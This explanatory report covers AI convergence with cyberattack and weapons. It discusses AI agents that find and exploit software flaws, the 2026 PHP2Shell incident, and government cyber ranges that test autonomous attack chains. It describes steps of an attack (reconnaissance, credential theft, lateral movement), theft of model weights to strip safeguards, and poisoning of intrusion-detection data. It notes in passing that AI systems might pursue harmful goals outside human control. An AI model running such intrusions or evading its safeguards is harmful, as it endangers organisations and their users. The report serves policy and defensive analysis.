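# AI combined with cyberattack and conventional weapons

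## What it means for AI to converge with other weapons technologies

AI convergence means combining artificial intelligence with another technology in a way that amplifies that technology's uses and dangers. The term comes from policy debates about weapons and security, not from computer science. Typical cases are software that helps a hacker break into a company's network, and a drone that recognises a vehicle on camera and flies into it without a pilot. Hackers and drones both did damage before AI played much part in either, so what matters is how much AI adds. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it.

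The definition follows *AI Convergence*, an undated overview page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. AI, biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and computing are all dual-use, meaning that they serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The institute argues that policymakers have mostly studied these technologies in isolation, assuming that the threats hardly interact, and that AI undermines this assumption because people can build it into all the others.

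It also calls AI "uniquely capable" of this, which probably goes too far. *Technology convergence*, the outline of a research programme at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses "convergence" for any new technologies that interact with one another or with older military ones, and lists robotics, 3D printing and nanotechnology alongside AI. *A Critical Juncture*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, groups AI with 3D printing and quantum technology as "enabling" technologies that speed up work in other fields. UK government research on convergence gives a famous example that involved no AI, the self-spreading program Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010. Ordinary information technology had by then merged with the systems that run industrial machinery, which gave the attackers a way in.

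Experts also have trouble spotting convergences in advance. For *Securing converged technologies*, Dwyer and Brough held 16 interviews and a workshop on the future of cyber security, and found that specialists often fell back on existing strategy documents and well-known technologies. Any list of convergences may therefore be partly based on earlier lists.

### Two kinds of convergence

The Future of Life Institute traces the risks to two origins, convergence by technology and convergence by security environment. Its briefs on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons appear to offer no fuller definition of either term, so this section uses working definitions. In convergence by technology, people apply AI directly to the production, functioning or use of the other technology. In convergence by security environment, AI changes the political and military conditions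 in which states or groups hold or use that technology.

Drones are an example of AI converging with another weapons technology. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Putting AI on board is one way to let the aircraft keep operating without the link, as the Secretary-General notes in the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024).

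Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a brief for the Future of Life Institute, describe a case that fits convergence by security environment, though they do not use the label. Russia, China and other nuclear powers keep some missiles on mobile launchers because they are hard to find. A country that can hide part of its arsenal can still strike back after a surprise attack, which discourages such an attack. If AI became good at picking launchers out of surveillance data, their owner would have a reason to build more missiles, or to fire them in a crisis before losing them. AI would have this effect without any change to the missile, the warhead or the launcher. Chaudhry and Klein add that imagined advances in surveillance matter as well as real ones, since the owner acts on what it believes the other side can see.

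The two kinds therefore differ in what evidence can establish. Engineers can test whether AI can steer a drone when its signals are jammed, but they can't test a surveillance system to learn how frightened a rival government is of it.

The classification also depends on which technology AI is converging with. Software that finds flaws in computer networks is convergence by technology if the other technology is cyberattack. If the other technology is a nuclear arsenal, and a government commands it through those networks, the same software changes the conditions under which that government holds its weapons.

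The institute's overview has headings for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and nuclear weapons. It has none for conventional weapons, meaning those that are not nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological, such as guns, missiles and armed drones, although both working definitions apply to them too. This looks more like a division of labour than a judgement that such weapons are safe from convergence, since the Future of Life Institute (2024) gives autonomous weapons and military AI their own heading in its recommendations on the US Senate's AI roadmap. In the nuclear brief, Chaudhry and Klein also call for a law requiring meaningful human control over every potentially lethal use of conventional weapons, arguing that a conventional war can escalate into a nuclear one.

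### Design aid, operator, target

AI can contribute to a weapon or an attack in three ways. One is as a design aid that helps someone make the weapon. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) cites a drug-discovery program that took under six hours on a 2015 Mac to list 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic. A person would still have had to make the chemicals.

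AI acts as an operator when it runs the weapon or the attack, for example when a program breaks into a network and decides for itself which machine to try next. *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, October 2023) described hacking that AI starts by itself as something to expect in the near term. Two years later, the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had orchestrated.

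AI can itself be the target of an attack. The clearest example is the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. A thief can then run the model without the developer's permission and, as Chaudhry and Klein warn in the cybersecurity brief, strip out its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports the same worry among participants at a 2025 roundtable. Another method is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a system learns from, so that a program meant to detect intruders learns to let some through.

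The same software can have two of these roles within a minute. For example, a drone's recognition software is an operator while it steers the drone, and becomes a target when the enemy disguises a truck to fool it.

### Terms for cyberattacks and for weapons

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, a company's web server might fail to check who is requesting a file, which lets a stranger read the payroll. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the vulnerability, in this case a short script that requests the payroll file. People often confuse the two, as Chaudhry and Klein do when they describe "zero-day exploits" as previously unidentified vulnerabilities. The difference matters for measuring AI because a system may be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at turning them into working exploits.

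A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about or exploit before the software's maker has a fix. The name means that the maker has had zero days to prepare. Zero-days are valuable, but many attackers instead use stolen passwords or old flaws that the victim never repaired.

A cyberattack usually involves more than breaking in. The attack chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to reaching the attacker's goal. For example, a thief who wants a company's payroll files might look for exposed servers, use an exploit to get into one, find an administrator's password on it, use the password to reach the machine that holds the files, and copy them. If the defender blocks one step and the attacker knows no way around it, the attack ends. An AI that is very good at four of these five steps may therefore still fail.

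An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal. For example, a chatbot can explain how to scan a network, while an agent can run the scan, read the result and choose the next command. Researchers often evaluate these agents on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person still decides to launch it but does not choose the particular truck or trench it attacks. A weapon's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is autonomous. A loitering munition, for instance, is a flying weapon that circles until it dives onto a target and explodes. It is autonomous in this sense if its software picks the target, but not if an operator does so over a video link.

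A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a human who decides. The United Nations report predicts much the same problems with target selection in these systems as in autonomous weapons: unreliable data, mistakes in recognising patterns, and poor handling of context. The human is supposed to catch these errors, but how often that happens is an empirical question.

### Risk as a product of three factors

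None of this yet shows how AI makes harm more likely or worse. For that, a formula familiar from national security work is useful. It appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report that a US think tank founded by atomic scientists published in May 2026:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the people who might do harm, and the report breaks it down further into intent × capability. Vulnerability means the weak points that let a threat through. The term is broader here than in software and includes overworked security teams and badly written rules. Consequence is the harm that results. The Future of Life Institute funded the report and helped to convene the workshops behind it, so the two organisations' agreement that convergence matters is not independent.

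In the formula, threat can be read as the chance that someone attacks, vulnerability as the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence as the loss if it does. Their product is then the expected loss. Because the factors multiply, modest increases compound. If AI raised each by 20 per cent, risk would rise by about 73 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728). Likewise, halving vulnerability would offset a doubling of threat.

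AI can raise all three factors. It raises threat mainly by increasing capability. It lets less skilled people attempt attacks that used to need experts, and lets experts attempt more of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a roundtable on biology made the same distinction between lowering barriers and raising the ceiling. Some researchers would also count AI systems themselves as threats if they came to pursue harmful goals outside human control.

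Organisations become more vulnerable when they install AI they do not fully understand. A hospital that relies on AI to spot intruders has a new weak point, because an attacker can poison the data or find inputs that the system misreads. Complexity adds to the risk, since every connection between systems can fail unnoticed.

AI can make the consequences of an attack or error worse, mainly through speed. When software acts in seconds, people have less time to check a report, call a counterpart or switch something off. AI can also increase the scale of harm, because an army that uses it to pick targets can strike more of them and repeat an error more often before anyone notices. The Federation of American Scientists cites a precedent in NotPetya, ordinary malware that spread automatically between connected systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target.

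In the formula, AI can lower risk as well as raise it. Defenders use AI to find and repair flaws, which lowers vulnerability, and its net effect on cyber risk depends partly on whether attackers or defenders find those flaws first.

The formula is also a rule of thumb, as the report warns, because the factors are not independent and attackers adapt to defences. For example, a gang might attack one of two hospitals each year, chosen at random, with a 50 per cent chance of success and a loss of $10 million if it succeeds. The expected loss is then $5 million a year. If the first hospital improves its security and halves the gang's chance of success there, the expected loss falls to $3.75 million with the threat held fixed. But if the gang notices and attacks only the second hospital, the expected loss returns to $5 million, and the first hospital's spending has protected only itself. Estimates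 from the formula are therefore suspect wherever an intelligent opponent can respond to changes in security.

### Which systems the word "AI" covers

The term "AI" covers everything from a small program that sorts pictures to the largest chatbots, and the Federation of American Scientists describes a camp of critics for whom it may be purely a branding term. A sceptic could therefore object that "AI raises the threat" is about as informative as "machinery raises the threat". This is a good objection to claims about AI in general, but it loses most of its force when a claim specifies the system. Three kinds of system matter most for cyberattacks and conventional weapons.

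A language model learns mainly from text and computer code, and produces more of both. It can read a program, suggest where the flaw is and write an exploit, and with tools attached it becomes the core of an AI agent. It typically fails by giving a fluent but wrong answer. An image recogniser takes a picture and outputs a label, perhaps "tank", with a location and a confidence score. It can be small enough to run on a chip inside a drone rather than on a company's servers, and it fails by mistaking a tractor for a tank or missing a tank under a net. Control software takes measurements such as position and speed and computes commands for motors or fins. Some of it involves learning, but much of it is conventional engineering of the kind autopilots have used for decades, which a manufacturer may still sell as AI.

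Chaudhry and Klein draw a similar distinction in their chemical and biological brief, which treats narrow tools that design molecules separately from language models that help with the surrounding steps. Combining AI with cyberattack and combining it with conventional weapons also involve different kinds of AI. A cyberattack by an AI agent relies on a language model and may not need an image recogniser, while a drone that homes in on a vehicle needs a recogniser and control software but no language model.

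Evidence about general-purpose AI often does not apply to narrow AI built for a single task, and vice versa. *Converging Risks* is mainly about frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so its remarks on lower barriers for novices do not automatically apply to the seeker in a missile. Progress in writing code does not improve an image recogniser. Some systems combine both kinds of AI. In a decision-support system, one part may label drone footage while another summarises intelligence reports, and an error in either can lead to a mistaken target.

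## How AI finds and exploits software flaws

A language model with the right tools can search a program for flaws by trial and error. It reads some of the code, guesses where a flaw might be, writes a test, runs it, reads the result and tries again. AI is a design aid here, because somebody still has to use the bug report or exploit it produces. People disagree mostly about whether that will be an attacker or the software's owner.

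### The search-and-test loop

Suppose an AI agent is looking for flaws in a program that opens image files. Each file begins with a header giving the picture's width and height, and the program sets aside memory to match. The agent might notice in the code that the program trusts the header, and guess that a file with a false size would make the program write past the end of that memory. To test the guess, the agent makes such a file and opens it in the program. If the program rejects the file, there must be a check that the agent overlooked, so it goes back to the code to find it. If the program crashes, the guess was probably right.

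Tools that show whether an input has triggered a flaw are older than language models. Developers can build a program with a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program and prints an error report as soon as it accesses memory it should not. Fuzzers, which run a program on many more or less random inputs, have used crashes to find flaws for decades. A language model can instead choose inputs by reasoning about what might trigger a flaw, then use the error report to choose better ones.

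A quick automatic test matters because most guesses are wrong. If one in a hundred is right, 300 guesses contain about three real flaws, and without a test a person has to check all 300 to find them. With an automatic test, the agent can discard the failures itself, so a model that is wrong nearly all the time can still be useful. The chance that at least one of the 300 guesses succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, if the guesses are independent. That assumption is generous, because a model that has misunderstood the code tends to repeat its mistake.

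Crash reports also help with training. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times, score the attempts automatically, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This works best when scores are fast and cheap to produce and hard to fake, and crash reports nearly meet these conditions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives this tight loop between training and use as a reason why AI may affect cyber conflict earlier and more strongly than other fields. Developers can also generate useful data at will, through experiments or by having systems play against each other.

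A crash shows that a program has a flaw, but not that an attacker can use it. To exploit the flaw, the agent has to make the program do something the attacker chose, which often takes several steps in the right order. Software can check whether an exploit worked too, for instance by testing whether the target ran a harmless command, but working exploits are rarer than crashes and the agent gets less feedback while developing them.

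Some flaws don't cause a crash. A web server that sends the payroll file to a stranger is running its code as written, and an automatic test can detect the flaw only if someone has specified who may read the file.

### From the AI Cyber Challenge to Claude Mythos

The US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, an early test of AI's ability to find and repair software flaws, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to do this without human help in real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws in the code. According to Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm whose system came second, the organisers awarded points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and patching it correctly, and rewarded speed and accuracy. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes the August 2025 final as the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability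 analysis.

The finalists' systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA reports this as 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched, percentages that fit the 63 challenges counted in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H. The slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* give 77 and 61 per cent because they divide by 70 known flaws. DARPA describes its 68 per cent as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 out of 54 would be 80 per cent. These are pooled results, so a single system may have done a good deal worse.

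In DARPA's semifinal a year earlier, the AI systems found 37 per cent of the flaws and patched 25 per cent. The results in the final were a large improvement, although the two tests differed. The semifinal used 5 code repositories, while the final used 28, with 54 million lines of code.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because a task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a combination of these. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, that pays for about 2,400 successful tasks, but the systems found only 72 distinct flaws, including 18 that nobody had planted. That is about $5,000 per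 distinct flaw. A single team working alone would not have paid to find the same flaw several times, so a fair figure probably lies between $152 and $5,000.

The 18 unplanted flaws may be better evidence than the planted ones, which can be easier or stranger than flaws programmers make by accident. Twelve were in Java, a language that prevents most memory errors, so the loop evidently works on more than simple memory crashes. The teams supplied 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the six in C. DARPA then paid finalists to keep working on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more vulnerabilities when the scheme ended in March 2026.

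These systems were purpose-built around language models. In April 2026 Anthropic described a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could do much of the same work. Anthropic reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. By "zero-day" the company means any flaw unknown to the developers, whether or not attackers knew about it. When it announced Project Glasswing, its program to use the model for defense, Anthropic cited thousands of zero-days.

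*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit real software vulnerabilities, against 66.6 per cent for the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell by about half. However, Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit for a memory error in a program that keeps virtual computers separate from the machine they run on (Artificial Intelligence Pulse, 2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* nevertheless concludes that the gap between finding a bug and exploiting it, which has always slowed attackers down, is now much narrower.

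Outsiders could check little of this at first, because over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws, it published a hash, a digital fingerprint of a document, so that it could later prove what it had known and when. Human reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them, and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. These results are good, but they measure how well the model rated the flaws it reported, not how many of its initial guesses were wrong.

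The people who receive such reports also have to sort through many bad ones. PHP, a programming language used on about 70 per cent of websites, has a small security team of volunteers and contractors. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) links the growing volume of reports to AI-assisted research, but gives no figure for how many of the bad reports came from AI.

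One finalist in DARPA's competition, by contrast, was more than 90 per cent accurate, according to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. The difference probably has less to do with the models than with who bears the consequences of a mistake. Competitors lost points for bad submissions, whereas somebody who emails PHP an untested guess loses nothing. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member has to read every report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict.

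### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The same team had a much more serious problem that autumn. In 2024 the firm Quarkslab had done PHP's first external security audit in years. While fixing one of its findings, a PHP developer noticed that if a request hit its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The team suspected that an attacker could exploit this but found no way to.

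Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, writes that the bugs found in 2024 went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. The PHP Foundation is more critical of its own team, calling the delay in fixing them "a structural failure". The team developed several fixes, but each would have broken existing software, opened new ways to crash servers, or required changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months.

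On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an initiative that OpenAI funds. Twelve days later a Calif researcher reported a way to exploit a flaw in PHP to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and on 24 August Google's security firm Wiz reported further ways to exploit it. A second, related flaw could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request. PHP's advisory rates each flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and the pair became known as PHP2Shell.

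How much AI contributed is disputed. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. OpenAI presented the find as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif, which had used generally available models with no special tooling, was more cautious and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Both companies have a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells models and Calif sells expertise. Still, people had known about the underlying problem for two years without finding a way to exploit it, and a team using a model found one in under two weeks. But the PHP Foundation had also arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and the full danger became clear only in August, which fits Calif's view that scanning the code with a strong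 model is not enough.

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. PHP released the fixes on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report, although several people had worked on them full time and eventually on weekends too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination with maintainers, researchers and security companies to prepare protections before disclosure.

The two flaws stayed secret until around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when their identification numbers began circulating online. The Hacker News says that disclosure had been planned for 22 October and that PHP published the details at about 14:00 UTC on the 21st. For most of a day, people knew that PHP had a critical flaw but had no fix to install. The EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. Some Wikipedia services and the forum 4chan went down while their operators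 patched, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026), and banks in Japan also went offline.

Amazon saw attempted attacks dating back to 17 October, three days before the leak and four before the fix. Either someone had found the flaw independently or word had already spread beyond the people preparing the patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

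Most of these attempts failed. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) quotes experts as saying that most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security firm Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the claim.

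Evidence of success came slowly. Researchers saw exploitation on honeypots, which are decoy servers set out to attract attackers. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria mentioned these sightings in late October, but he knew of no real breach and thought none of the public exploits worked. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed exploitation, but *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) found that the feared mass attacks had not happened.

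Three days later, there were reports of real, small-scale break-ins. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes at least six successful exploitations seen by the firm GreyNoise and a campaign that another firm, Dream, uncovered and attributes to a Chinese actor. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed these by country and version to 240 targets, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of the 24, they only installed a way to get back in later. They went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government. The PHP flaw did not give them full control of a firewall, so they combined it with a Linux flaw. Dream found traces of several AI tools, including Claude Code and DeepSeek, but these traces do not show how much of the exploit AI wrote.

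On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the alarm had been justified, which security professionals were still arguing about in December. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't settle the question, because the alarm itself made people patch. The difficulty of the exploit must also have helped prevent one. Sanabria thought defenders had "lucked out" so far, since Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits and had kept them private.

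### The race between patch and exploit

A patch protects users only once they install it. Its release also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old code with the new and work out what the developers changed. Attackers then race to exploit the flaw before users install the patch, and a simple model shows how AI might affect that race.

Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 10 days. The share still unpatched after t days is then

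U(t) = 2^(−t/10)

On day 1, 93 per cent of systems are still unpatched, and by day 20 the share has fallen to 25 per cent. If AI cuts the time needed to write an exploit from 20 days to one, nearly four times as many systems are exposed when the attack begins, even though the flaw and the owners' behaviour have not changed.

The 10-day figure is illustrative, and patching often takes longer in practice. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to be exploited. The table compares that pace with two faster ones.

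| Time to patch half of the remaining systems | Unpatched when exploit is ready on day 1 | Unpatched when exploit is ready on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 87% | 6% |
| 10 days | 93% | 25% |
| 55 days | 99% | 78% |

At the measured pace of patching, more than three-quarters of systems are still vulnerable to an exploit that takes 20 days to develop. A faster exploit therefore helps attackers less than the 10-day model suggests. AI-written exploits take the most protection away from organisations that patched within a week or two, which used to be reliably early enough.

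Faster patching still helps when the exploit is ready on day 1, mainly for owners whom the attackers have not reached yet. The day-1 column shows almost no benefit, but attackers can't hit everything on the first day. The average system stays exposed for another 13.5 days when the halving time is 10 days, and for 6.3 days when it is 5.

The model underestimates how many systems stay unpatched for a long time. If the share of vulnerable systems halved every 55 days, only about 1 per cent would still be vulnerable after a year, but Verizon found about 8 per cent. The model also counts only from the patch, while in the PHP case the attempts began four days earlier, when every affected server was vulnerable.

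Most seriously, it does not account for the fact that attackers cannot always break into an unpatched system. The firewall attacks came two or three days after the PHP release, when more than 80 per cent of systems would still have been unpatched under the 10-day model. Yet the attackers, using an exploit tailored to a single product, got into only a tenth of the firewalls they had chosen to target. Wiz described an "exceptionally complex chain of steps" behind its own demonstration. If AI makes it easy to adapt an exploit to each kind of target, this difficulty will protect fewer unpatched systems, and October's low success rate will be a poor guide to the next case.

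### Attack, defence and who owns the code

Lohn points out that there is no consensus on whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, and that "advantage" can mean several things, including the incentive to attack, the money each side must spend and the damage done. Many people believe attackers do have the advantage there, in contrast to the military planners' rule of thumb that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Lohn asks the narrower question of how AI would shift the current balance, whatever it is.

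Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might affect each. He identified 44 expected effects but did not find that they favour either side overall. He expected AI to strengthen some advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He called the individual assessments preliminary, and they also depend on how capable AI becomes and how far developers can control access to it, either by restricting who may use a model or by removing cyberattack material from its training data.

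Several of his arguments fit the PHP case. One that favours attackers is that defence requires reliability. An attacker loses little if an exploit fails, but a faulty patch to PHP could have broken software across the web, which is why the fix stalled in 2024. Another is that defenders have more bureaucracy, and the consensus rule of PHP's security team is a fair example. AI that only finds flaws faster removes neither obstacle, and may make both worse by adding to the queue of flaws to fix.

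The arguments Lohn lists in favour of defenders include that attackers must penetrate all defences, and the firewall attackers did need a second flaw. Another is that attacks take time, which defenders have used to patch. AI seems likely to weaken this argument by shortening that time. But breaking in is only part of the attack chain, and the UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges to test the whole chain.

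Results will also differ between defenders. A large bank can pay people to watch its network around the clock, but Lohn notes that smaller organisations can't afford large teams or the most talented defenders. AI might give these organisations some of the expertise they lack, but only if somebody installs it and acts on its findings. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber programme for defenders with few resources.

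The optimistic case for defence is that developers can search a program for flaws before release, when attackers can't yet reach it, and that one repair protects every future user. Attackers can start only after release, and have to find a flaw the developers missed. Anthropic, which sells such models, makes a similar argument in its announcement of Project Glasswing. It adds that the same models can produce new software with far fewer bugs, and hopes defenders will gain a "durable advantage".

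How much protection a program's owner gains by fixing flaws before release depends on whether attackers' searches find the same flaws. Suppose current models could find 100 flaws in a program, and the owner finds and fixes 90 of them before release. If attackers' models find only flaws that the owner's model also found, they will find none of the remaining 10. If the two searches are independent and equally good, attackers will find about 9 of the 10, and they may need only one.

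The PHP case is some evidence of overlap. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the same root cause within two weeks, so attackers could plausibly have found it too, and the repair deprived them of a valuable flaw. However, Calif and Wiz used the same OpenAI model, which makes the overlap less surprising. The seven further flaws in November also suggest that many flaws remained in PHP.

Stronger models will keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, so a search before release protects a program only until a better model arrives. Owners can stay ahead of attackers by repeating the search with each new model if they get it first, as with the limited release of Mythos Preview. Relying on this seems reasonable for a browser or an operating system whose maker can send updates to users within days.

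It is a much worse bet for software that nobody maintains. PHP also runs inside storage devices, corporate appliances and, in Sanabria's example, a 12-year-old home router. Devices like these may never get another update, while the models attackers can use against them keep improving.

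## How AI agents carry out whole cyberattacks

A working exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine, which rarely holds what the attacker wants. An AI agent that also carries out the rest of the attack chain is operating the attack rather than only helping to design it.

The set-up can be simple. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives its agents a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools installed. A long attack produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the surrounding software summarizes the earlier commands and output, a technique mentioned in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). If the summary leaves out a password, the agent may have to find it again.

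### The steps of an attack

Reconnaissance means finding out which machines a network has and what they run. It suits AI agents because it is tedious, produces pages of output that somebody has to read, and can be done for many targets in parallel. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the security firm TrendAI, which studied three sets of attacks on Japanese organisations, compares the work to "looking for unlocked doors" and thinks AI has mainly let attackers try thousands at once. But an agent that probes everything is easier to detect if defenders are monitoring the network.

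A model that is good at finding software flaws can supply an exploit to get into a system, but it often doesn't need one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Agents can also benefit from earlier break-ins. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the US research organisation RAND describes how one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress. In practice, attempts to get in still often fail. The attackers who used the PHP flaw had AI tools but got into only a tenth of the firewalls they targeted.

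Once inside, the agent looks for credentials such as passwords, keys and hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords that computers store to check logins. People leave passwords in configuration files and scripts, and an agent can search these much faster than a person can. It is less clear how well agents can steal credentials from systems that protect them properly. Windows has a feature for this, Credential Guard, but AISI had to switch it off in its hardest range because it did not work well with the simulation.

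The agent then uses what it has found to reach other machines, which is called lateral movement. Agents have struggled with this. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that automatically built 1,148 test networks from 287 attack chains. Its developers found that agents were substantially better at breaking into an early machine than at continuing through several parts of a network. Results from *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggest why. Models often did well at a single task, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put such tasks in order or recover from their own errors. For example, an agent might crash the service it was using to get in, wrongly conclude that a firewall was blocking it, and spend the next hour trying to get round the firewall.

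In the last step of an attack, the attacker copies the data, encrypts it for ransom or breaks something. Agents have copied data out of simulated networks, but tests often stop once an agent has the access it would need for this step. AISI warns that even its hardest range does not show whether a model could keep its access or do damage in a live network.

### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones to test AI agents on a whole attack against a small, weakly defended company network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps in 9 stages. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

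In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

An agent can be good at every step and still fail most of the time. If it has the same chance p of getting through each of n steps, and one failure ends the attack, its chance of finishing is

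P = pⁿ

In a 32-step attack, an agent that succeeds at 96.3 per cent of steps completes the whole attack about 30 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 98.4 per cent doubles the completion rate to about 60 per cent. Small gains in reliability therefore make a large difference in long attacks, but they are easy to miss in a benchmark that tests tasks separately.

If every step were equally hard, as the formula assumes, failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average. In its seven failed attempts, Mythos Preview completed about 18 steps on average, which suggests that a few difficult steps later in the chain stopped it. An agent that notices a failed step and can retry it also has better odds than the formula predicts.

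AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, and it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. However, the newer version also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment, and the earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

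These results also depend on how much text the tester lets the model read and write in each attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models on shorter tasks, rated by how long they take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so AISI needed harder tasks to measure how much further it might go. Six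 tasks is a small sample, and AISI had timed few humans on them.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing that harder test, Zero Energy, with the US security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows machines are split into separate groups for office work, management and research, and they run software that watches for malicious activity. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the company signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The builders left no weak path for the models to find, although AISI's earlier ranges had included one.

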